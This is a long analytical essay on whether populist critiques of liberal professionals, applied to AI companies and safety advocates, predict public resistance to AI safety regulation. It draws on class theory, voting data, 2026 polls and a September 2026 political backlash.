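# The "out of touch elite" critique of AI developers and safety advocates, and what it predicts for trust in AI safety rules

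## Who the critique is about and what it is supposed to predict

Populist politicians have long described university-educated professionals as an elite that lives apart from ordinary people and governs in its own interest. Critics on the right and the left now describe the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) and the people who campaign to make it safe in similar terms. If the description catches on, AI safety rules may lose public support because voters might see them as another project of an elite they distrust, as many came to see climate policy and pandemic measures. Voters might instead demand tougher rules to keep that elite in check.

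The critique resembles an older complaint about elites. *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (Hawley, 2019) is a standard version of that complaint. Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, described an upper class whose members live in the United States but "identify as 'citizens of the world'", and whose "primary loyalty is to the global community". In mid-September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, the US Defense Department posted on X: "Americanism, not effective altruism." Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence to choose how to do the most good, and its donors are a large source of money for AI safety work.

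Both texts present concern for humanity at large as conflicting with loyalty to the nation. Hawley's evidence that the professional class had chosen humanity over the nation was a few quotations from professors. Effective altruists state their concern for humanity openly. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes their core idea as using rational processes to do the most good for the most people in the world. On this charge, the slogan is closer than the speech was to what its targets say they believe, though paying for malaria prevention abroad is far from disloyalty to the nation.

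The movement goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. It grew through universities and online communities, with causes such as malaria and farm animal welfare (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Some members later turned to AI because they believed advanced systems could escape human control or even destroy humanity. Many adherents therefore took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The movement's best-known champion was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation.

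### The people in question

Critics often treat as a single elite several groups whose jobs and interests differ.

AI developers are the firms that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, headed by Sam Altman, and Anthropic, headed by Dario Amodei. These leaders decide when to release a model, and their companies depend on selling it.

Company staff are the researchers, engineers and others who work under company leaders, and they sometimes act politically on their own account. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on slowing AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi stresses that the signers asked only for US government support for an international effort to develop the tools for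 a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself.

Safety advocates are people and groups outside the companies' management who press for limits on AI because of severe risks. Only some come from effective altruism. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues for federal oversight in the name of national security, families and the workforce. The public face of Humans First, which also wants careful regulation, is Amy Kremer, a longtime supporter of Donald Trump. Still, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) raised the question of whether she was fronting, knowingly or not, for a movement launched by effective altruists.

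Philanthropies and test organisations work alongside these groups. The main philanthropy is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and used to be the administration's "AI czar", accuses it of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI, according to Fortune (2025). It has also funded an AI developer, and Scribner notes a reported gift of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Test organisations such as METR, a nonprofit in California, and the AI Security Institute, a unit of the British government, examine models for dangerous abilities.

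The groups overlap. Senior executives signed the staff statement. Anthropic's early employees and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, although neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Some critics go much further and treat the groups as one. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a Stanford student paper, Wang (2026) describes political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits, politicians and industry leaders as one network that set out to win public support for a slowdown. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. It is hard to see how effective altruists could be both plotting to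 hold the industry back and giving its owners an excuse, unless the two critics are talking about different people.

Voters may not draw these distinctions either. Technology writer Jasmine Sun observes in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) that most people know nobody who works at an AI company or on AI governance, and that many group OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech". She uses "AI populism" to mean the view that AI is an elite political project to be resisted.

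### What safety governance consists of

Safety governance covers the laws, standards, testing bodies and company commitments intended to prevent severe harm from AI. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), expects such rules to take the form of independent testing and public reports on companies' internal safety procedures and on incidents.

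Proposals vary a great deal in strictness. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part, and they could not put a model on the market until it met the programme's safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). This resembles drug approval. New York's RAISE Act requires AI safety standards, and another bill in Congress would make companies build in a "kill switch" that a human can activate. The strictest of these proposals came in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and to create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence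 (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

A voter could easily favour incident reporting and oppose a ban, which is one reason to be careful with claims about "the public" and "safety regulation". Some AI rules, such as copyright laws and local moratoria on data centres, are not safety regulation because they deal with other complaints, even where the same politicians champion them.

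### What counts as populism

"Populism" here has the meaning that the political scientist Cas Mudde gave it in 2004, which is narrower than hostility to elites. He defined it as an ideology that sees society as split into two homogeneous and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and that wants politics to express the people's general will. This definition is called ideational because it treats populism as a set of ideas, while others treat it as a style of speech or a kind of party. Mudde (2021), in *Populism in Europe*, says the ideational approach had become dominant by then. Because the core idea covers so little, it combines easily with other ideologies. Left-wing populists tend to focus on the elite's wealth and global business ties, and right-wing populists on its culture and values.

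Populism differs from other attacks on elites in its moral claim. In remarks published by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), Mudde said that other ideologies also set the people against an elite, but populists add that one side is pure and the other corrupt, so compromising makes a person corrupt. According to History News Network, Mudde's distinction between the two sides is "based on your values" rather than on money or position. Müller (2017) argues in *What Is Populism* that criticizing elites is not enough to make someone a populist, since every American candidate runs "against Washington." In his account, populists also claim that they alone represent the people and deny that their opponents are legitimate.

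Under these conditions, widespread dislike of a chief executive does not by itself count as populism. A call for higher taxes on AI billionaires is ordinary criticism of the rich, because the two sides can negotiate the rate. It becomes populist once the speaker treats the billionaires as enemies of the people with no rightful say in the matter. The Defense Department's slogan goes some way in that direction by opposing effective altruism to "Americanism". This implies that the movement's adherents don't belong to the nation, though most have broken no law and many are Americans.

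### The argument under test

The argument that the public will resist AI safety rules has several steps, and people who make it seldom state them all. Here, "liberal professionals" means university-educated, mostly urban and left-leaning people who work as experts in government, law, education, media, health or management.

1. The populist critique of liberal professionals has a definite content. It charges them with distance from ordinary life, self-interest presented as virtue, authority without accountability, moral condescension, and entry closed by credentials.
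2. Critics describe AI developers and safety advocates in the same way.
3. The description fits them.
4. The public sees safety rules as that elite's rules.
5. People reject rules that come from an elite they distrust.
6. Therefore the public will resist safety regulation.

The conclusion does not depend on whether the description fits, because voters act on what they believe about an elite, and a false belief can defeat a law as well as a true one. Replying to Hawley's 2019 speech, Seguin and Gorman (2019) argued in *What conservatives get wrong about cosmopolitans* that people who call themselves citizens of the world are not so elite. A finding like that can refute the description without reducing the resentment. Accuracy does matter for deciding what to do about the distrust. If the charges are false, better information or different spokespeople might help. If they are true, the companies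 and campaigners would have to change how they recruit and whom they answer to.

The list also does not establish that ordinary people believe what the critics write. A magazine essay or a post from the Pentagon is evidence about critics, and claims about public opinion need separate evidence.

It is also doubtful whether people see safety rules as the elite's rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued that they should, suggesting that AI companies that ask for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. This is usually called regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it regulates. But the industry has also spent heavily against safety rules. A pro-AI political committee with $100 million behind it chose as its first opponent Alex Bores, the New York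 assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the attack helped Bores, who was far from the front of the race at the time. Voters who watched that contest had little reason to see the RAISE Act as the industry's own project.

### Two predictions from the same distrust

The whole prediction depends on the assumption that people who distrust an elite will also reject its rules, and there is a competing hypothesis.

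| | Resistance hypothesis | Constraint hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | People who distrust an elite will oppose the rules that elite recommends | People who distrust an elite will want rules that bind it |
| The elite's role in voters' eyes | Author of the rules | Target of the rules |
| Who should support AI safety rules least | Those who distrust AI leaders and advocates most | Those who trust them most |

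*A Promise to America*, Roberts's foreword to the Heritage Foundation's policy book for a conservative presidency, contains both attitudes within a few pages. Roberts accuses global elites of shielding decisions on climate, trade and public health from national electorates and of handing power to "left-wing 'experts'", which is the reasoning behind the resistance hypothesis. He also compares the worst of the large technology companies to drug dealers who prey on children, and demands that federal policy stop them. Roberts distrusts both regulators and technology executives, but he wants fewer rules from the regulators and more rules on the executives.

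In most disputes over expert advice, one group recommends a rule and another must obey it. Epidemiologists recommended pandemic restrictions, and the whole population lived under them. With AI, the two groups overlap. Altman and Amodei have publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and their companies would be the first to bear the cost of a testing law. A distrustful voter can therefore see the same bill as either a trick by the companies or a restraint on them. Most safety rules also require nothing directly of ordinary people, which should favour the constraint hypothesis, although opponents argue that the rules would harm the whole country by causing it to fall behind China.

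Hawley's own record fits the constraint hypothesis. He attacked the cosmopolitan class in 2019 and introduced the AI testing bill six years later. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) presented the bill as a check on Big Tech. In the same week of September 2026 in which the Defense Department posted its slogan, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender quotes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Sanders, on the left, reached a harsher version of the same position. This is evidence about two senators, not voters, and both have political reasons to attack large companies whatever their voters think about AI risk.

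In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek reported in December 2026, 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91 percent said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. If the same people answered both questions, at most 9 percent did not back guardrails, so at least about seven in eight of those who distrusted the leaders backed them. Distrust of AI leaders does not, on its own, turn most people against the idea of safety rules. But the question did not specify who would write the guardrails, and the resistance hypothesis is about what happens when people think they know who wrote them.

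## The populist critique of liberal professionals

The complaint about professionals has definite content, as the first step of the argument requires, though the writers who developed it disagree about much else. It started among Marxists and former Marxists who wanted to know which class would replace the capitalists, and populist politicians picked it up much later. Five books and one essay, published between 1941 and 2024, developed most of it. Each changed the account of either who belongs to the elite or what the elite does wrong.

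### How the idea developed

In *The Managerial Revolution*, James Burnham (1941), an American philosopher who had recently broken with Trotskyism, argued that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class in every country, whether its government was fascist, communist or democratic. By managers he meant the people who direct the technical work of production, such as plant superintendents, production managers and the heads of government bureaus. He excluded scientists and ordinary engineers, whom he counted as highly skilled workers, and executives whose job is to turn a profit. He defined a ruling class as one that has special control over the means of production and takes a privileged share of what they produce. Capitalists held that position through ownership, and he expected managers to hold it by controlling a state that owned the factories.

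Much of this was wrong. Burnham expected Germany to win the war and the Soviet Union to break apart, and Orwell observed in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* that events had refuted his predictions wherever anyone could check them. Orwell also thought, correctly, that the theory was weakest for the United States, where private capitalism was still vigorous. But Burnham's way of reading ideas survived. He wrote that a ruling class cannot openly defend its own power, so it has to claim to speak for "humanity", "the people" or "the future", and that the useful question about an ideology is whose interests it expresses. He did not think the managers had met to plan a takeover, and he thought the intellectuals who worked out their ideology believed they were serving everybody.

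The name "professional-managerial class" dates from 1977, when Barbara and John Ehrenreich tried to explain in *The professional-managerial class* why the American left had become so middle class. They defined the class as salaried mental workers who own no means of production and whose main function is "the reproduction of capitalist culture and capitalist class relations". Teachers, social workers, advertising writers, engineers and middle managers keep the existing order running, some by shaping what people believe and others by organizing how they work. The Ehrenreichs rejected Burnham's conclusion, arguing that top managers join the ruling class while the rest remain subordinate to it.

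The Ehrenreichs added the idea that professionals and workers are in conflict. Around 1900, engineers and "scientific managers" broke skilled trades down into simple motions, which moved knowledge from the workers to the office. The Ehrenreichs thought professionals exist as a mass group only because of transfers like this one, and that their relationship with workers stays antagonistic however kind an individual teacher or social worker is. In everyday contact, they saw hostility and deference from workers, and contempt and paternalism from professionals.

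The historian Christopher Lasch moved the argument from the workplace to the neighbourhood and the nation in *The Revolt of the Elites*, published in 1995, a year after he died. The Ehrenreichs had described professionals who interfered too much in working-class life, but Lasch thought professionals had withdrawn from the rest of the country. In *The treachery of the elites*, a short version for a British newspaper, he wrote that they had more in common with their counterparts in Brussels or Hong Kong than with most of their fellow citizens, and that many had stopped thinking of themselves as Americans in any important sense. He blamed meritocracy in part. In a passage from the book quoted by Econlib, he argued that people who believe they earned their position have little sense of "an obligation to live up to responsibilities inherited from the past". Much of Hawley's 2019 speech on citizens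 of the world restates Lasch.

In *Listen, Liberal* (2016), the left-wing journalist Thomas Frank applied the idea to the Democratic Party. He asked why Democratic leaders who were brave on cultural questions gave way on economic ones. He accepted the usual explanation, campaign money, as part of the answer. But he also thought the United States had, alongside its hierarchy of money, a hierarchy of merit, learning and status, and that the Democrats had become the party of the people at the top of it.

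Michael Lind, a writer and professor of public affairs, made education the main dividing line. In an interview with Sibarium (2020), *Michael Lind on Reviving Democracy*, he described a class war between a university-educated managerial and professional class and a working class of all races whose schooling ended at high school. He borrowed Burnham's vocabulary for his book *The New Class War*, but according to the Washington Examiner's *Michael Lind's class war*, he gradually drops it in favour of a college-educated "overclass". He wants to make this overclass share power again, as it did in the mid-twentieth century, rather than overthrow it.

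In *Books by Musa al-Gharbi*, the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi defines "symbolic capitalists" as elites whose wealth and position depend on "what they know, who they know, and how they're known". In his 2024 book announcement, *We Have Never Been Woke Preorders Live*, he wrote that these people are among the main beneficiaries of growing inequality and increasingly use talk of social justice to justify it. They sincerely believe in equality but also expect others to treat them as an elite, according to the chapter outline Free Black Thought published in *We Have Never Been Woke*, so al-Gharbi does not simply call them hypocrites.

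### The five charges

Together, these works contain five charges. No writer makes all five with equal force, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The charge that professionals are distant from ordinary life comes mainly from Lasch, who describes a separation that reinforces itself. Professionals marry one another, and their two incomes pay for private schools, health cover and security, so they have little reason to care about the public versions. In an example Lasch took from the journalist Mickey Kaus, two lawyers earning $60,000 each marry, as do two clerks earning $20,000 each, so one household has $120,000 and the other $40,000. Had each lawyer married a clerk, as Lasch says lawyers once married their secretaries, both households would have had $80,000 from the same four wages, and their lives would have been more alike.

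The charge of self-interest presented as virtue goes back to Burnham, who wrote that managers "naturally tend to identify the welfare of mankind" with their own interests. The Ehrenreichs gave a more concrete explanation, that reforms create jobs for reformers. Early twentieth-century laws against child labour and laws requiring school attendance gave work to factory inspectors, truant officers and teachers. But those laws also did children a great deal of good, and the Ehrenreichs themselves call the developments of the period progressive. The charge is therefore limited, because a reform can benefit both reformers and everyone else.

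In *Critics Respond to We Have Never Been Woke*, al-Gharbi quotes a National Review writer who doubted that the emotions behind recent movements for racial and sexual equality, "however hypocritical", could be explained mainly by class interest. Al-Gharbi can answer that sincerity and self-interest coexist, which is his thesis. But if both sincere and insincere conduct count as evidence of self-interest, nothing could count as evidence against it. A fairer test would look at cases where professionals support something that makes them lose money or status.

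The Ehrenreichs and Frank both draw on the sociology of professions to charge that professionals have authority without accountability. A profession claims knowledge that takes long training to acquire, a commitment to public service, and the right to govern itself, so that only a doctor may judge a doctor's work. Frank argues that professionals therefore prescribe for everyone but answer to their peers and clients. The Ehrenreichs' example is midwifery, which was important to European immigrants and to rural Americans, black and white. In the early 1900s, American authorities outlawed or discredited it and professional medical care replaced it, though the families who had relied on midwives had not chosen the change.

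Moral condescension is a way for people whose rank comes from education rather than property to display their status, by holding the approved opinions. Al-Gharbi argues that professionals also use these opinions to justify other people's failure, portraying the losers as deserving their lot for thinking or saying the wrong things about race, gender and sexuality. Lasch had earlier accused the new elite of a crusade "to sanitize American society", whose aims included smoke-free buildings and the censorship of pornography and hate speech.

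Another complaint is that credentials restrict entry to the professions. Long training keeps out people who cannot afford it or were never steered towards it, while professional parents know how to prepare their children. The Ehrenreichs reported that children from professional families were more than twice as likely as working-class children to enter professional occupations. Frank's example is the administration Barack Obama assembled in 2008. The columnist David Brooks approvingly listed members of it, nearly all of whom had Ivy League degrees, and joked about a "valedictocracy". Frank complains that nobody asked whether the members of a government drawn from one class would think alike.

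The charge that professionals are a closed class fits the Ivy League and the offices its graduates fill much better than it fits college graduates in general. The share of American adults with a college degree has risen from roughly 7 percent in 1960 to nearly 40 percent, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's introduction to an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann, and a class that takes in that many new members is hardly closed.

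### Two versions, left and right

In the left version of the critique, Frank and the Ehrenreichs argue that professionals betrayed workers by taking over institutions that workers had built or depended on and then no longer serving them. According to In These Times' *How Democrats Went From Being the 'Party of the People'*, Frank traces the change to a decision by Democratic leaders in the 1970s to push labour unions aside and court white-collar professionals. Bank bailouts and free-trade deals followed. A sympathetic reviewer in Current Affairs' *Listen, Liberal* (2016) thought this account blamed the unions too little, because the labour movement had done part of the damage to itself.

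In the right-wing version of the critique, professionals control schools, media and public agencies, and use them to impose changes on how other people live. The American Conservative's *Christopher Lasch & The Revolting Elites* identifies Lasch's most important insight as the widening gulf between elites and a mainstream America "whose moral codes and traditions they hold in contempt". The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, extends Lasch's remark about smoke-free environments to the mask guidelines and vaccine mandates of the 2020s.

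The two versions support opposite policies. Frank's argument implies that government should do more about wages, banks and monopolies, while Kling's implies that public agencies should do less. Lind tries to combine them. His remedy, quoted in Patheos' *The Managerial Elite*, is new mass-membership organizations that are accountable to working-class people, not donors, and do the work that trade unions, powerful churches and local party machines once did.

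Most of this criticism of elites is not populism in Mudde's sense, because it does not require a pure people. Burnham expected every society in the foreseeable future to have a ruling class. The Ehrenreichs and al-Gharbi describe a social position with built-in temptations, and al-Gharbi counts himself among the symbolic capitalists. Lasch comes closest to populism, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Blaming the Elites* attacked him for it. The reviewer wrote that Lasch believed in the decency and seriousness of common people despite soaring divorce rates and abysmal levels of political knowledge. The reviewer added that if the remedy is for the elite to set a better example to the lower classes, that "hardly sounds like populism". Politicians add the moral division between a pure people and a corrupt elite, which most of these writers leave out.

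### The education divide in voting

Voting data give the critique its best empirical support, though the support is only partial. *Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right*, by Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty, uses surveys on more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2020. In the 1950s and 1960s, less educated voters and lower-income voters both tended to support social democratic and similar parties. By the 2010s, support for these parties had gradually shifted toward higher-educated voters, while high-income voters continued to vote for the right. The title compares the educated left to India's learned Brahmin caste and the high-income right to its merchants.

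This matters for the critique because it identifies two elites where Hawley and Lind mostly see one. Frank partly anticipated this with his hierarchies of money and merit, but he called them "contented partners in power", which does not wholly fit elites who back opposing parties. The pattern also appears in countries with very different party systems, so it is hard to blame on decisions by Democratic leaders in the 1970s or on Donald Trump.

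The fullest account for the United States is Grossmann and Hopkins's *Polarized by Degrees* (2024). Unlike Frank, they argue that Democratic politicians still stand on the left over redistribution, regulation of business and social programmes. Other questions, however, became more central to politics and pushed white voters with and without degrees in opposite directions. Voters who share professionals' respect for scientific expertise and comfort with social change came to feel alienated from a Republican Party that attacks educated elites. If Grossmann and Hopkins are right, workers did not leave because the Democrats gave up on economic policy. Their account also weakens the charge that professionals act purely from self-interest, since well-paid professionals who vote Democratic are often voting for higher taxes on themselves.

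The size of the swing is less certain than its direction. The introduction to the Niskanen Center's *Understanding the diploma divide with Matt Grossman and Dave Hopkins* says that John F. Kennedy carried whites without degrees by two to one in 1960 and lost college-educated whites by the same margin, and that those ratios have now reversed. The figure for whites without degrees cannot be right. Kennedy won just under half of the national vote, and more than nine in ten adults had no degree, so a two-to-one lead among whites in that group would have given him a landslide. "Reversed" also overstates the change as of 2024, when Kamala Harris won college-educated voters by what the same introduction calls a comfortable margin.

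No one seriously disputes that college graduates have moved towards the Democrats and people without degrees towards the Republicans, a shift documented in the Pew Research Center's *Changing Partisan Coalitions in a Politically Divided Nation*. For a long time this was a pattern among white voters, but Zingher (2026) finds signs in the 2024 results that it now extends to Latinos and Asian Americans, whose less educated voters moved sharply towards the Republicans. He concludes that the two parties are divided less by race and more by education than they were a decade ago.

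The voting divide does not show that professionals dominate everyone else, because it could also arise if people with and without degrees simply disagreed about immigration, religion or trust in science. The Patheos writer also challenged Lind's claim of domination by asking how a managerial elite could be an oligarchy when Trump, the supposed champion of the people, had lost the popular vote. Trump won it in 2024, so that objection no longer works as he put it. But an elite whose preferred candidate has lost two of the last three presidential elections does not rule through elections. Lind would have to show that it rules through courts, agencies, universities and companies whoever wins. In the podcast introduction to *How the diploma divide transformed American politics*, Grossmann gives Lind some support by describing how educated liberals won the culture war and how a backlash made the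 parties more evenly matched.

### Are teachers, nurses and corporate lawyers one class?

The Marxist Callinicos complained in 1983 that the label "white-collar employees" lumped together company executives, senior civil servants, schoolteachers, nurses and typists, and asked what, if anything, they had in common. The Ehrenreichs' class is narrower, since they had already put clerical workers in the working class. But it raises the same question, and the writers themselves draw its boundaries in very different places.

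| Writer | Where the line falls | Share of the US population |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | The top of the hierarchy of professional status | About a tenth |
| Lasch | The top of the income scale | About a fifth |
| Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich | Salaried mental workers who own no means of production | 20 to 25 percent |
| Lind | University education | About a third |

A schoolteacher belongs to the elite on Lind's definition and very likely not on Lasch's. Even the Ehrenreichs wrote that there is "simply no way to classify registered nurses as a group", since one nurse trained for two years at a community college and changes beds, while another supervises hundreds of staff. They also described a deep rift separating managers and engineers, whose jobs depend directly on business, from the liberal professions in universities and non-profit agencies. Each side viewed the other with distrust and contempt.

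The Ehrenreichs answered that classes blur at the edges, and that managers and academics differ about as much as steelworkers and clerical workers, who are both undeniably working class. They preferred a social test from the economist Paul Sweezy, under which two families belong to the same class if they marry freely with one another. Children of professionals mostly married other professionals, and Lasch's example of lawyers suggests that this habit later grew stronger.

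Sociologists can study a class with blurred edges, but a politician who accuses a class of unaccountable authority has to be able to say who holds that authority. A corporate lawyer who drafts a merger has it, but a nurse on a night shift mostly follows other people's instructions, and Frank admits that some accountants at neighbourhood tax-preparation chains are just scraping by. The charges fit best at the top of each profession, and critics who extend them to everyone with a degree make a small group look more menacing by treating it as a large one. The Ehrenreichs themselves later wrote about the class's "rise and fall" in *Death of the Yuppie Dream*.

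### Are populist leaders not elites too?

Many populist politicians who attack the elite plainly belong to it. Hawley went to Stanford and Yale Law School, and Trump is a billionaire with a degree from the University of Pennsylvania. Writers who make the critique are not outsiders either. Lind has taught at Harvard and Johns Hopkins, and Frank's list of professionals includes "people who write books like this one".

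A defender can answer that an accusation is no less true because a member of the accused group makes it, and that insiders may know the group best. Populists can also reply that, on Mudde's account, the people and the elite differ in values and not in wealth, so a rich man who shares the people's values is on their side. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the sociological half of the case, because membership in the elite then depends on agreement with the speaker rather than on income, schooling and marriage.

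Burnham's own theory supports the objection more strongly than the charge of hypocrisy does. He held that rising groups always speak in the name of the masses, who do most of the fighting before a new minority takes the privileged place. Orwell summarized Burnham's next book as saying that one ruling class replaces another and that all talk of democracy and equality is humbug. Anyone who uses Burnham to ask whose interests the professionals' ideals serve has to ask the same about the politicians who denounce them. Lind's proposal at least addresses this problem, because permanent organizations that answer to working-class members would check whichever elite was in office.

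### Does detachment show that a policy is wrong?

Strictly speaking, the populist critique does not show that professionals' claims are false, because where an idea comes from doesn't determine whether it is true. Lasch's example of the smoke-free environment illustrates this. The people who campaigned for smoking bans may well have been prosperous, health-conscious and rather pleased with themselves, but tobacco smoke still causes cancer. Burnham wrote that experiment and observation can settle disputes between scientific theories, and that only ideologies need to be judged by the interests behind them. Much populist argument about expertise treats scientific questions as ideological ones.

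A better argument for the critique than guilt by association is that most policies mix a factual claim with a judgement about what matters, and training confers authority only over the facts. A doctor can say how far a rule will reduce infections, but the doctor's opinion on whether the reduction is worth closed schools or lost wages counts for no more than a shop assistant's. People whose own work and income would survive the rule are also likely to underrate its costs. Their detachment does not prove the policy wrong, but it is a reason to look hard at the costs that the people who made it would not bear.

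Frank makes much the same distinction. He calls professionalism "inherently undemocratic" as a political ideology because it ranks the views of experts above those of the public, but he adds that nobody objects to rules requiring trained pilots on jetliners. He worries about what happens once experts stop seeing themselves as trustees for the public and start to look after their own interests as a class. This is a claim about conduct, so evidence from a particular profession can support or refute it. It differs greatly from science-related populism, the view that ordinary people, and not an academic elite, should decide what counts as true.

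## The critique of AI safety advocates

Critics were making the populist complaint about AI safety campaigners well before most Americans had heard of them. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, argued on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", "doomer" being a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Fortune reported that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a small circle of effective altruist donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Trump took up the argument ten months after Sacks's post.

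### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Coxon argued that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

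By September 13 the thread had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put that at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who had left OpenAI in similar circumstances. Coxon's former colleagues mostly didn't contradict him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

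Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that every leading company give "employee-like access" to outside evaluators, who would check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He named METR as an example, compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement immediately. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for slower development.

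The counter-attack came in less than a week. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his co-hosts on *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors, suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. On Monday, September 14, Trump wrote that there was a "sick conspiracy". He classed fear of AI as a hoax, along with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Chip stocks had just plunged after Amodei's essay, and *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) treats that drop as the likely motive. The same day, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at the podcast's summit in Los Angeles, and Trump assured the audience that the robots would not take over.

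The Defense Department then posted its slogan about Americanism. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to lift every restriction on how the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had mocked "defective altruism" earlier in the year. Scribner reported that Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

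After that the attacks became more personal. On September 15 the New York Post published Barrabi (2026), *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists*, which described METR's staff as "woke elitists" who believe in open borders. Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks had suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The following week a memo circulated in the White House in which a Trump political adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the effective altruist network and called these ties "The Anthropic knot" (Curi and Caputo (2026), *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). By October Trump was calling AI holdouts "the enemy". In The New American, a right-wing magazine, Kyrylenko (2026), *Trump Declares AI Holdouts "THE ENEMY" As Washington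 Targets Tech Critics*, objected that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights.

### Who spread the attacks

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, investigated whether the backlash was honest scepticism or an organized campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, then identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine predated September and spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

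Many of the busiest accounts had an interest in the outcome. Johnston lists the White House, the *All-In* podcast, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and three political groups that oppose AI regulation: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. But he also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few on the left, like Jim Stewartson, dismissed safety fears as industry hype. Johnston concludes that the charge of running a concerted messaging campaign applies equally to the people making it.

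Johnston writes as a supporter of regulation. His article appeared in Model Republic, whose website links to the social media accounts of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. He searched for attacks on safety advocates, so his data can't show how many people were defending them, or what the same search would have found among accounts that effective altruist donors support. The data also come only from X. Coordination could explain a joint spike after a post with 170 million views, but so could many people reading the same news. The data are decent evidence that people with a stake in AI were among the loudest critics, but weak evidence that they organized the rest.

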